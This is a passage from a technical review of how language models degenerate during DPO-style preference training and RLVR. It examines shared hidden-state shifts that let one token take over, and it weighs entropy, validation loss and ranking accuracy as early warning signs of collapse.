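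Li and colleagues count a model as collapsed if one token takes most of the lost probability or if most samples are degenerate. Three of the 14 models, including Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, meet only the first condition. Standard repetition checks did not flag most of their text as broken, but these checks can miss a token takeover that starts after the visible answer ends. Of the three models that did not collapse, two were trained for at most three times the basic length.

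### One shift at every position

At each position, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the final hidden state. The output layer has a list of the same length for every token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of the two lists is the token's logit. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is $e$ times as probable as the other token.

Li and colleagues subtracted the starting model's hidden state from the trained model's and split the difference into two parts:

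$$h_t-h_t^{\text{start}}=\bar b+r_t$$

The shared shift $\bar b$ is the average difference over all positions, and $r_t$ is what remains at position $t$. The shift pointed in almost the same direction for every prompt. In six runs, the shift for a typical answer had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the overall average, where 1 means an identical direction. Shifts measured on better and worse answers also matched closely, with similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

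A shared shift is not unusual. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) approximates the effect of DPO with one fixed shift, and Li and colleagues found a shared shift after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The shift matters here because of its effect on the output and because the ranking loss does little to limit it.

To measure this, Li and colleagues added only the shift to the starting model and scored held-out answers again. These are the results, in nats per token, for four models that collapsed.

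| Model and data | Change in better answer | Average change in worse answers | Typical change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, driving | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.7 |

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so it barely changes while both answers become extremely improbable. The trained shifts changed the scores more than the gap. Random shifts of the same length did too, but the imbalance was roughly 3 to 20 times larger for the trained shifts.

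Training builds the shift even though the loss hardly responds to it, partly because raising the probability of an unrelated token lowers the probability of every token in the worse answer, which reduces the loss. The better answer also becomes less likely, because an update to the shared weights affects every position in both answers. Yuan and colleagues describe the same coupling in terms of gradients.

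### The dose

Whether the shift causes a takeover depends on how far behind the rising token started. At position $t$, let $m_t$ be the starting model's lead, meaning the logit of its top token minus that of the rising token. Let $g_t$ be the gain, or how much more the shift raises the rising token than the top one. The dose is their ratio:

$$D_t=\frac{g_t}{m_t}$$

If the shift is the only change, the log-odds of the rising token over the old top token are

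$$g_t-m_t=m_t(D_t-1)$$

so the rising token wins once the dose exceeds 1. This is the two-answer threshold again, with the lead in place of $\log N$ and the gain in place of $G/\beta$.

Suppose the log-probability of "bread" starts 20 nats above that of "textt", and the shift reduces this gap by 20 nats per unit of dose. At a dose of 0.75, "bread" is still about 150 times as probable as "textt", but at 1.25 the ratio is reversed. A gradually growing shift can therefore produce a sudden change in the text.

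Li and colleagues calculated the dose in 510 snapshots taken during training. While the median dose was below 1, no token became the top choice at more than half the positions in the worse answers. In the nine collapsing models they tracked every 50 steps, the median dose was between 1.1 and 4.1 when one token did so.

The threshold holds partly by definition, because a shift acting alone can't make a token the top choice at a dose below 1. In the snapshots from these runs, the position-specific changes $r_t$ also never caused a takeover by themselves, but they can prevent one. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median dose for the word fragment "e" reached 2.75, but "e" was the top choice at only 29% of positions, and the text stayed nearly as fluent as before.

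The tokens that take over are often rare ones with unusually large output-layer weights, because the same shift raises their scores more. In the starting models, these tokens were typically 17 to 39 nats behind the top token. But ordinary tokens can take over too, as "Conf" did when Llama-2-7B collapsed on UltraFeedback.

### Four tests of cause and effect

A shift that accompanies collapse need not cause it, so Li and colleagues manipulated it in four ways.

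The change in the model's hidden states can be separated into a shift shared across positions and a part specific to each position. Adding only the shared shift to the starting model's hidden states made the takeover token the top choice at nearly every position, while adding only the position-specific part rarely did.

Next, they trained Llama-2-7B again but subtracted the average shift from the hidden states before scoring the worse answers in the loss. Making one token more likely through the shift no longer lowered those scores, and no single token came to dominate the output. The shift kept most of its length but pointed away from individual tokens.

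In the third test, the researchers inserted the trained shift into a starting model that had no preference training. The takeover token, "textt", then dominated the model's text on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same length did not have this effect. When the researchers removed the part of the shift that raised "textt", the model collapsed onto a different token, so the problem is not specific to "textt".

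Finally, they took the collapsed Llama-2-7B and subtracted the shift's effect on the logits as it wrote.

| What they subtracted | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| The boost to "textt" | 22% |
| The eight largest boosts | 65% |
| Half of the whole effect | 0% |
| The whole effect | 7% |

This is rare evidence that collapse can be at least partly reversible. The repaired model wrote normal text but did not use the answer format from its training data, a format the collapsed model had never learned.

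Together, these tests are strong evidence that the shift causes the takeover under this loss. They provide less evidence about text quality in general. On UltraFeedback, a model trained with the shift hidden from the loss still wrote poorly, and an outside reward model scored its answers higher than the starting model's on only 20% of prompts.

### Better ranking, worse answers

Li and colleagues also compared 17 runs that trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback with different losses, controls and training lengths. Two public reward models not used in training scored one answer per run to each of 300 held-out prompts. Runs that were better at ranking held-out answers tended to produce text that outscored the starting model's less often. The rank correlation was −0.78 with one reward model and −0.79 with the other.

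Most of this correlation comes from the difference between two groups of runs. Six runs, including the DPO ones, had ranking accuracies of 63–66% and won 52–68% of comparisons under the first judge. The other 11 had accuracies of 67–76% but won only 6–26%. Among those 11 alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.3. The result is a good reason not to use ranking accuracy to choose between losses, but it is weaker evidence that accuracy gains within one method harm the text.

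The share of the lost probability that stayed on the starting model's ten most likely tokens was a better guide. Its correlation with the win rate was 0.74 under one judge and 0.87 under the other.

### How far the loss keeps pushing

Why did this loss cause takeovers when ordinary DPO did not? Li and colleagues point to what they call demand, the gap per token at which a loss has nearly stopped pushing. They set this point at a scaled margin of 5, where the push is about 1% of its initial strength. For DPO the scaled margin is βΔ, and dividing by the answer's length gives

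$$\text{demand}=\frac{5}{\beta\,|y|}$$

The UltraFeedback answers averaged 182 tokens, so at β = 0.1 DPO's demand is 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token. The per-token ranking loss does not add up the tokens' log-probabilities, so its demand is 5/β, or about 42 nats at β = 0.12. SimPO's demand is about 2.4 nats at typical settings.

The table compares these losses on UltraFeedback. Training length is again given as a multiple of the basic run's, and the last column shows how often a reward model rated the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's. The models are Llama-2-7B unless stated otherwise.

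| Loss | Training length | Demand (nats) | Median dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained, Llama-3.1-8B | 3× | 2.4 | 1.30 | 86% | 3% |
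| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made almost no difference, which suggests that the reference model is not what protects DPO. Li and colleagues instead attribute the protection to DPO's low demand.

Demand can't be the whole explanation, though. SimPO passed a dose of 1 with a demand of 2.4 nats, far below the starting model's median lead of 17.5. The per-token loss also damaged the text when a larger β reduced its demand to 0.5–5 nats, but DPO runs with similar demands stayed close to the starting model.

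### Does this explain collapse in DPO at small β?

Lowering β increases how far DPO must move log-probabilities to reach the same loss. For a 182-token answer, the required change grows from 0.3 nats per token at β = 0.1 to 5.5 at β = 0.005, the setting at which Tulu-2-7B became degenerate. The loss therefore keeps changing the model for much longer, and a shared shift might grow until one token dominates the output. This inference is untested, because nobody appears to have measured the shift in a DPO model that collapsed at small β.

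The available evidence points against a takeover by "textt". A demand of 5.5 nats is less than a third of the median lead, and DPO's demand would not reach 17.5 nats until β fell to about 0.0016. Li and colleagues trained with DPO at values of β down to 0.0003, where the demand is about 92 nats, and the dose never passed 1. As β fell, the lost probability did concentrate on fewer tokens, but almost none went to the rarest part of the vocabulary, which looks more like squeezing.

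These runs don't rule out a takeover in longer or more aggressive DPO training. Demand describes the point where the loss would stop changing the model, and a run can end long before reaching it. Li and colleagues trained on about 15,700 pairs, a quarter of the number that Liu, Liu and Cohan used for Tulu-2.

Most of the experiments also started from base models, whereas preference training normally follows SFT. The exception was a Llama-3-8B model with SFT, which Li and colleagues trained with the official SimPO settings. No token took over, even when they trained for three times the basic length. SFT had enlarged the lead over likely takeover tokens by at most 22%, so they expect it to delay a takeover rather than prevent one.

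### Broken text without a takeover

The basic SimPO run on Llama-2-7B failed differently, producing strings of unrelated words rather than a repeated token. The model's probability had spread thinly across the vocabulary, a pattern Li and colleagues call diffuse degradation. The run's dose was only 0.29 and standard checks flagged 0.7% of its samples, but the reward model scored the starting model's answers higher on 93% of prompts.

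The shared shift doesn't seem to cause this failure. Adding SimPO's shift to the starting model left its samples about as natural as before, with an average improbability of 0.6 nats per token under the starting model. Samples from the fully trained SimPO models averaged 3.1 to 4.3 nats per token.

The model that began with SFT got worse in a similar way. After the basic run, the reward model scored this model's answers higher than the SFT model's on 63% of prompts. With three times as much training, that share fell to 34%, although ranking accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. No token's median dose reached 0.4, so a developer who monitored only the dose would have missed the decline.

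### How early the shift gives a warning

The shift can give a long warning of a takeover by one token. Li and colleagues ranked tokens by how much the shift raised them. In seven of nine collapsing models, the token that took over had entered the top eight beforehand, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. The takeover lasted 100 to 300 steps, and ranking accuracy had levelled off long before it began.

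The study found this pattern only in finished runs, when it was already known which token to look for. A developer watching a live run would see eight candidates at every step, even in a healthy run, because some tokens always rank highest. The study does not report a false alarm rate. The dose is easier to interpret because it has a natural threshold, but it also requires a candidate token.

The largest boost to any single token is more informative than the length of the shift. SimPO's shift in the basic run was longer than the one that made the per-token model collapse (114 compared with 84), yet no token took over. The largest boost was only 3.4 nats after fine-tuning on example answers alone, compared with about 75 in a collapsed Llama-2-7B.

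Li and colleagues made only one forecast in advance, for a single model, Llama-2-7B. In two runs that trained all the model's weights, the takeover came when the learning rates of all steps so far added up to about 0.00017. From this, they predicted that a third run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. They repeated only the main settings, with two extra random seeds each, and both repeats collapsed onto the same token as the first run.

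### Preventing the takeover

To prevent collapse, Li and colleagues kept the shift hidden from the loss and added a penalty on its length, a penalty on its largest boosts, or both. The second penalty is a smooth version of the maximum boost:

$$\lambda\,\kappa\log\sum_v e^{(W\bar b)_v/\kappa}$$

Here $(W\bar b)_v$ is the boost to token $v$, κ controls the smoothing, and λ sets the penalty's strength. On the driving data, they also added an SFT term on the best answer.

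With these controls, no single token dominated in any of four models that had collapsed without them, even though three of the models trained for three times the basic length. At most 12% of samples were degenerate, and ranking accuracy stayed at 94–96%. In longer runs, probability sometimes shifted in ways these controls did not prevent. At six times the basic length, OLMo-3 needed a further penalty on the position-specific changes, and OLMo-2 still drifted into repeating forms of the same word with that penalty.

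Li and colleagues tested three existing remedies: the SFT term alone; DPO-Positive, which penalizes a fall in the better answer's probability; and N-DPO, the method from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, which holds the two answers' combined probability near its starting value. In all three runs, a single rare token still gained 71–81% of the lost probability. But with the SFT term alone, 2% of samples were degenerate, compared with 6–12% with the new controls on the same model.

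The UltraFeedback results also suggest that the SFT term does most of the work of keeping the text good.

| Training of Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 25% |
| Shift hidden from the loss | 20% |
| Shift hidden, largest boosts penalized | 17% |
| SFT term only | 64% |
| New controls with a weak SFT term (weight 0.1) | 52% |
| New controls with a full SFT term (weight 1) | 65% |
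| DPO, β = 0.1 | 68% |

The first and last of these runs used pairs of answers and the others used lists of four, so small differences mean little. But controlling the shift without an SFT term left the model worse than when it started, and adding the extra controls to a full SFT term gained only 1 point.

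## Does entropy give early warning?

Entropy often changes around the time a model collapses, but it rises in some collapses and falls in others, and it also falls in many healthy runs. So a change in entropy is weak evidence that the model's answers have got worse, though it is a good reason to read them. The clearest advance warning so far came from a rule that combined entropy with two other measurements.

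Entropy is an attractive monitor because it takes little extra computation. A language model already computes next-token probabilities, so a developer can track their entropy without using a judge. Next-token entropy is different from the variety of whole answers, which can shrink while the wording becomes more varied.

### Two signals in preference training

The most direct evidence about DPO comes from Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. Their hinge loss stops pushing two answers apart once the better one leads by 1 nat per token, and an added term penalizes making the better answer less likely than it is under the reference model. For each loss they tried six regularization settings, training for one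 pass through either UltraFeedback or a private set of over 100,000 preference pairs. They used a separate reward model to compare the trained models' answers on 433 prompts with answers from other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Win rates often improved as the better answers in the training data became somewhat less likely, so Shi and colleagues looked for signs that this decline had gone too far. They propose two, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is a fall in the entropy of those ten tokens, which reaches its maximum of 3.32 bits when all ten are equally likely. The second is a fall in their total probability.

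In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy typically rose early in training and later fell. Shi and colleagues interpret the rise as useful flexibility, because the starting model strongly favours the tokens of the better answers, and good alternatives become more likely as those tokens lose probability. They interpret the later fall as a sign that the better answers' tokens have become less likely than other candidates, which now hold most of the probability.

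The reversal matters because a model passes through the same entropy twice. At 2 bits it may be improving or getting worse, and you can only tell which by whether entropy is rising or falling. The variety of word sequences across prompts kept rising after the reversal, so it would have given no warning.

Shi and colleagues report that the turning points of entropy "often coincide" with those of the win rate for DPO and IPO. With the 35B model on the private dataset, entropy fell clearly after 500 steps in one DPO run and one IPO run, and the win rate fell too. With the 7B model on the same data, the win rate improved when entropy began to rise again. But they give no correlation for either signal and don't count how many runs fit the pattern.

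The second signal, a fall in the ten tokens' total probability, has less support. It appeared only in hinge runs with the 7B model on UltraFeedback, and not in hinge runs on the private dataset at either model size. Entropy kept rising in the runs where it appeared, so a developer who watched only for falling entropy would have missed the problem.

Shi and colleagues identified both signals in the same curves they used as evidence for them. They suggest stopping a run once entropy drops below a threshold, but did not test any threshold. If entropy and the win rate change direction at the same time, entropy helps a developer return to a checkpoint near the win rate's peak, but gives little warning before the peak.

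### One alarm without the other

Suppose a model has written "Keep the loaf in a paper" and is about to generate the next token. The table shows the model's probabilities for that token before training and after two kinds of damage.

| | Likeliest token | Each of the next nine | Total of the ten | Entropy of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 95% | 2.50 bits |
| One token takes over | 86% | 1% | 95% | 0.75 bits |
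| Probability spreads out | 15% | 5% | 60% | 3.19 bits |

When one token takes over, entropy falls sharply but the total stays the same. When probability spreads out, entropy rises and the total falls by more than a third. We would expect the first pattern when a model writes only "textt", and the second when it strings together unrelated words.

The first pattern can also be harmless. If the likeliest token is "bag", the model may simply have learned the right word.

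These entropies are calculated after rescaling the ten probabilities to sum to one, a step the paper doesn't state explicitly. Without rescaling, the entropy would be 2.44 bits before training and 2.36 bits after the probability spreads out, so both alarms would go off. Anyone comparing entropy values between studies needs to check whether the probabilities were rescaled.

Sampling settings can also hide the damage. Shi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the other 40% in the last row were spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, this would raise the top ten tokens' share of the probability to more than 99%. The model's text could then look fine until someone sampled at a temperature of 1.

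### Evidence from automatically checked answers

Most recent work on entropy and collapse comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether each answer is correct. RLVR has no preference pairs and often no KL term. Its results can show how entropy behaves when a model breaks down, but not the β below which DPO collapses.

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the group teaches the model nothing. For a group of $g$ answers, each correct with probability $p$, the chance of this is

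$$p^g+(1-p)^g$$

With eight answers per group, half the groups are useless when $p$ is 8.3%, and 85% are when $p$ is 2%. A model that rarely finds a correct answer can therefore stop learning.

### A threshold of 0.18 nats

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) tested whether entropy can identify bad starting points before reinforcement learning begins. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on example solutions to 5,000 coding problems and saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps using GRPO without a KL penalty. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and used three random seeds for each model.

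A checkpoint was flagged if the entropy of the answer's first token, averaged over 40 problems, was below 0.18 nats. Pass@10 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. The table shows averages over the three seeds.

| Model | SFT passes | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | Change in pass@10 from before to after GRPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
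| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.227 | 80.6% | −6.7 |
| Qwen | 1.9 | 0.163 | 75.0% | −1.7 |
| Qwen | 2.9 | 0.156 | 67.1% | −6.1 |
| Qwen | 3.8 | 0.171 | 60.8% | −11.0 |
| Qwen | 5.8 | 0.120 | 48.1% | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.399 | 86.1% | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0.274 | 89.1% | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek | 3.8 | 0.285 | 88.1% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 5.8 | 0.185 | 88.8% | +2.1 |

The last column comes from a separate evaluation with more samples, so its scores aren't comparable with the peaks.

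Aphale and Liu chose the threshold using the Qwen results from one seed. For that seed, it flags the checkpoints with 1.9, 2.9 and 5.8 passes but misses the one with 3.8, which had an entropy of 0.192 nats and turned out badly. On the three-seed averages in the table, it flags that checkpoint too.

The Qwen checkpoint with 1.9 passes is also flagged, though it was a good starting point for GRPO. It lost the least in GRPO and had the highest final score of the five, and Aphale and Liu recommend stopping there. The one unflagged Qwen checkpoint lost 6.7 points.

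For DeepSeek, the threshold flags none of the four averages, and all four models improved. The threshold therefore raised no false alarms on the averages, but with no failures in the sample, this result can't show whether it would detect one. The margin was also narrow, since DeepSeek's lowest average was 0.185 nats and the published spread implies that at least one of its three seeds was below 0.18.

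DeepSeek may have been safe for another reason. It solved 35–41% of problems on a single attempt before GRPO, so few of its groups were useless. Qwen solved only 15–19%, and in one run that started from the most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint, its success rate fell to 2%.

Across the 15 Qwen runs, entropy before GRPO had a rank correlation of 0.69 with peak pass@10. But the number of SFT passes ranks the five average peaks perfectly, so entropy may mainly be a rough measure of how long SFT lasted. Entropy measured ten steps into GRPO had a higher correlation, 0.82.

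A second alarm goes off if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. In the Qwen runs, it flagged the checkpoints with 2.9 and 5.8 passes but again missed the one with 3.8. It also came too late for the run from the most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint, which had peaked at step 50. Stopping that run at step 150 would save computing time but wouldn't prevent the model's decline.

Raising entropy artificially did not help. Aphale and Liu retrained the worst checkpoint with label smoothing, which teaches a model to leave some probability for every token in the vocabulary. This gave it the highest starting entropy in the study and the lowest peak pass@10, 21.4%. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did not help the original checkpoint either, lowering its peak from 52.7% to 46.1%.

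### When entropy rises at collapse

*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that collapse came with a sharp rise in entropy instead. The paper covers four combinations of model and dataset, with Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B trained on mathematics and question answering.

They define a run as collapsing at step $t$ if its reward falls below half its value at $t$ within the next 50 steps and stays there for at least 10 steps. For example, if the reward is 0.6 at step 200, it must fall below 0.3 by step 250. By this definition, the four runs collapsed between about step 160 and step 600. Nobody can apply the definition at step $t$ itself, because it depends on later rewards.

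To find out where the extra entropy came from, YSS and colleagues estimated how each token's update changes the entropy at its position:

$$\widehat{\Delta H}=\eta\rho A\,\Big[\sum_j p_j^2\,(H+\log p_j)\;-\;p_s\,(H+\log p_s)\Big]$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability of the token the model wrote, $H$ is the current entropy and η is the learning rate. $A$ is positive if the answer scored above its group's average, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer.

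Suppose the model gives "bag" 90% and "box" 10%, with $A$ and ρ both equal to 1. Rewarding "bag" lowers entropy by 0.04η, while rewarding "box" raises it by 0.36η. If $A$ is −1, the signs reverse. Entropy therefore grows when training rewards unlikely tokens or penalizes likely ones.

Before collapse, the running total of these estimates followed the measured entropy closely. Across the four combinations, rank correlations ranged from 0.756 to 0.951 and Pearson correlations from 0.518 to 0.942. These correlations don't measure how well entropy predicts collapse.

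The more important evidence comes from an intervention. Ignoring updates with a large predicted increase in entropy kept all four combinations stable throughout the plotted steps. Ignoring updates with a large predicted decrease as well made all four collapse earlier than the ordinary runs. On one dataset, Gemma3-4B collapsed at about step 250 instead of step 500 or later. This suggests that entropy growth helps cause these collapses.

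However, YSS and colleagues deliberately picked settings that collapse. Their limit on updates took effect only once a token's probability had grown tenfold, compared with a factor of about 1.2 in common settings. The study included no ordinary runs that stayed healthy, so it can't show how often a rise in entropy would be a false alarm.

### Falling entropy in successful runs

Entropy also often gives false alarms, falling sharply while performance improves. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO. Entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. Training reward kept rising, and the best checkpoint averaged 45.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, up from 21.2% before training.

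Low entropy may still have limited the model. Xu and colleagues' method, which balances updates that raise entropy against those that lower it, reached 52.4%. Simply adding a reward for entropy worked less well. After about 400 steps, entropy grew out of control and answers became much longer.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. A fall in overall entropy may mean that the model has dropped errors or redundant wording, or that it has lost correct ways to solve a problem. In one comparison, a training method finished with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies.

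*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. In other versions of the agent, entropy grew too high. The healthy range lay between the two, but this evidence comes from one project.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, also saw unusual entropy as a 30-billion-parameter model declined irreversibly. They track another warning sign, the mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the training software and those computed by the answer-generating software. This mismatch grew from 0.014 to 0.027 in one unstable run. The measure doesn't apply to DPO on a fixed set of pairs, because the model generates no answers during training.

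### A KL penalty that changed the form of collapse

A KL penalty can change the monitored metrics without preventing the damage. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems. They rewarded the model for its own certainty, measured in several ways, instead of checking its answers. Answers were about 7,300 tokens long at the start of training and were capped at 8,192.

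| What earned reward | KL coefficient | Final accuracy | Final answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low next-token entropy | 0 | 13.9% | 8,100 |
| Low next-token entropy | 0.005 | 12.7% | 1,038 |
| High probability of the written text | 0 | 13.9% | 8,000 |
| High probability of the written text | 0.005 | 14.2% | 1,170 |
| Large gap between the top two tokens | 0 | 13.3% | 8,180 |
| Large gap between the top two tokens | 0.005 | 14.1% | 1,170 |

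When the model was rewarded for low entropy, accuracy peaked at about 16% and then fell, with or without the penalty. Without the penalty, answers grew nearly to the length limit. The penalty made them very short but did not improve final accuracy. For the other two rewards in the table, the penalty raised final accuracy by less than 1 point.

The KL penalty may not be the only reason for the change. In their main results, Jin and colleagues report short answers after 100 steps for all these rewards, with the same stated settings and no KL penalty. The form a collapse takes may depend partly on chance.

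The penalty also changed entropy far more than accuracy. For the reward based on the written text's probability, one entropy measure ended at 0.006 without the penalty and 0.145 with it, while accuracy differed by 0.3 points.

### What should a monitor watch?

*Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, makes entropy more useful by combining it with reward. It counts a run as collapsed only if a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. Training then returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes with a lower learning rate and a stronger reward for entropy. The new settings probably matter, because Dong and colleagues found that returning to an earlier checkpoint alone did not prevent collapse.

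*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) provides the strongest test, on agents that also earned reward for their predictions. Its rule requires a decline in entropy, a prediction score of at least 0.95 and a length of at least 95% of the limit. The researchers set these cutoffs using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule unchanged to new runs. It detected all three held-out collapses of the type they studied.

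Entropy alone would have raised three false alarms in that study. In one of those runs, entropy fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. The researchers had already seen these dips when they decided to combine the measurements, so avoiding the false alarms was not an independent test of the combination.

The table separates rules tested on new runs from patterns that researchers found afterwards.

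| Signal | How researchers tested it | Lead time shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of top-ten entropy in DPO and IPO | found afterwards | none, as it often turns with the win rate |
| Entropy below 0.18 nats before GRPO | set on Qwen, then applied to DeepSeek | available before training, but no DeepSeek model failed |
| Entropy halved by step 150 of GRPO | set on the Qwen runs | none for the worst run, which peaked 100 steps earlier |
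| Sharp rise in entropy in RLVR | found afterwards | none reported |
| Lower entropy, saturated predictions and length near its limit | frozen, then applied to new runs | 73, 53 and 13 steps |

The level of entropy is the least useful signal to watch. Values near zero occur in successful runs, and studies measure entropy at different positions, over different sets of tokens and in different units. No threshold in these studies has detected a collapse in a model family other than the one used to set it.

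The direction of a change in entropy is more informative when another measure also changes, such as reward, answer length or the total probability of the top ten tokens. A sudden rise or fall in entropy deserves attention, because a model can fail by becoming too random or too certain.

A developer running DPO at a small β could measure both of Shi and colleagues' signals on a fixed set of prompts and compare them with their values at the start of the run. When either signal reverses, the developer could save a checkpoint and sample full answers from it. None of these studies fixed an entropy rule in advance and then tested it on a new β sweep, so it is unknown how long before collapse such a rule would trigger in DPO.

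## Do validation loss, ranking accuracy and extreme token probabilities give early warning?

None of these three measurements gives a dependable early warning. Validation loss doesn't reliably reveal a model that writes broken text, ranking accuracy can stay high in such a model, and extreme changes in token probabilities also appear in models that have improved. The measurements remain attractive because a developer only has to compute the probabilities of the answers in held-out preference pairs, without generating text or using a judge.

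A good warning sign would change before quality falls, and its value when quality falls would be similar across models. Most of these measurements fail the second test, and several also fail the first.

### The lowest loss can belong to a broken model

Validation loss is the training loss computed on pairs kept out of training. Developers often save several checkpoints during a run and keep the one with the lowest validation loss, because a later rise suggests the model has begun to memorize its training pairs.

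Liu and colleagues followed this practice in every run of their β sweep, saving a checkpoint every 500 steps, or about a dozen per run. At β = 0.005, even the Tulu-2-7B checkpoint with the lowest loss produced degenerate text. The loss may have risen late in that run, but they don't publish the loss curves.

Validation loss can also rise without the model getting worse. Zephyr is an earlier model built from the same Mistral starting point. Liu and colleagues report that its developers saw overfitting during DPO but found that it did no harm, so they kept the final checkpoint. Zephyr scored 13.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Choosing the checkpoint by validation loss at the same β gave 14.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

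### Equal losses at different β

Comparing validation losses between values of β is worse still. As Kruzhilov points out, the DPO loss for a pair depends on β and the preference margin only through their product:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\right)$$

Two models therefore have exactly the same loss if one has a quarter of the other's β and four times its margin. The table shows two invented runs, both scored on the same held-out pair. For this pair, the reference model's log-probability is 40 nats higher for the worse answer than for the better one.

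| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Preference margin Δ (nats) | 30 | 120 |
| βΔ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| DPO loss | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Rescaled DPO loss | −10.7 | −43.0 |
| Pair loss without β or the reference | 10.0 | almost 0 |

Run A has changed the relative probability of the two answers by a factor of $e^{30}$ and run B by $e^{120}$, but a developer would see no difference in the DPO loss. Kruzhilov uses the alternatives in the last two rows to tell such runs apart.

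Kruzhilov's paired runs, in which the learning rate rose as β fell, came close to this. The table gives their final validation losses and the ratio of the two models' KL divergences from the reference.

| Model and data | Loss at the larger β | Loss at the smaller β | KL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | 0.5219 | 0.5210 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, HelpSteer3 | 0.5847 | 0.5826 | 10.3 |
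| Ministral-3B, UltraFeedback | 0.6591 | 0.6624 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HH-RLHF | 0.6593 | 0.6607 | 3.1 |

The losses converge because the gradient on the margin shrinks as βΔ grows. The loss falls faster at first in the run with the larger β, then slows, and the other run catches up. The convergence isn't always smooth. On HH-RLHF, a noisy dataset of human judgements, the two losses were still 0.03 apart after one pass through the data.

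The UltraFeedback losses ended only 0.001 apart, but the model with the smaller β scored about 14 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and about 2 points lower on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions.

When losses differ across values of β, ranking models by loss can be misleading. The DPO loss starts at log 2 (0.693) for every β. At β = 0.001, a margin of 100 nats lowers it only to 0.644, so a model that has changed a lot seems to have learned little. In one set of Kruzhilov's runs, the model trained at β = 0.015 had the lowest validation DPO loss, although it had learned less than the models trained at β = 0.002 and β = 0.

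### Does the loss work at a fixed β?

Within a single run β is constant, so the loss values are comparable. A developer can at least check whether the loss starts to rise before the model gets worse.

In the UltraFeedback run at β = 0.01, validation loss fell from 0.573 after half a pass to 0.520 after five passes and then stayed about level, while the KL divergence rose from 0.47 to 0.81 nats per token. Kruzhilov scored only the finished model, which does not show whether its answers got worse during the run or were never as good as the other model's.

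In the HH-RLHF run at β = 0.005, loss did rise, from a low of 0.634 after two passes to 0.661 after six. The KL divergence grew from 2.7 to 4.1 nats per token over the same period. There are no quality scores for this run, so we can't tell whether loss began rising before quality fell, after it fell, or without any fall in quality.

A broader test gives little support for using validation loss as a warning. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of several sizes over a grid of settings. To avoid comparing losses across β, it ranked the learning rates separately at each β, once by final validation loss and once by overall benchmark performance. The two rankings didn't agree consistently, and how closely they agreed varied a lot with model size. Across the full grid, lower loss went with better results on some benchmarks and worse on others.

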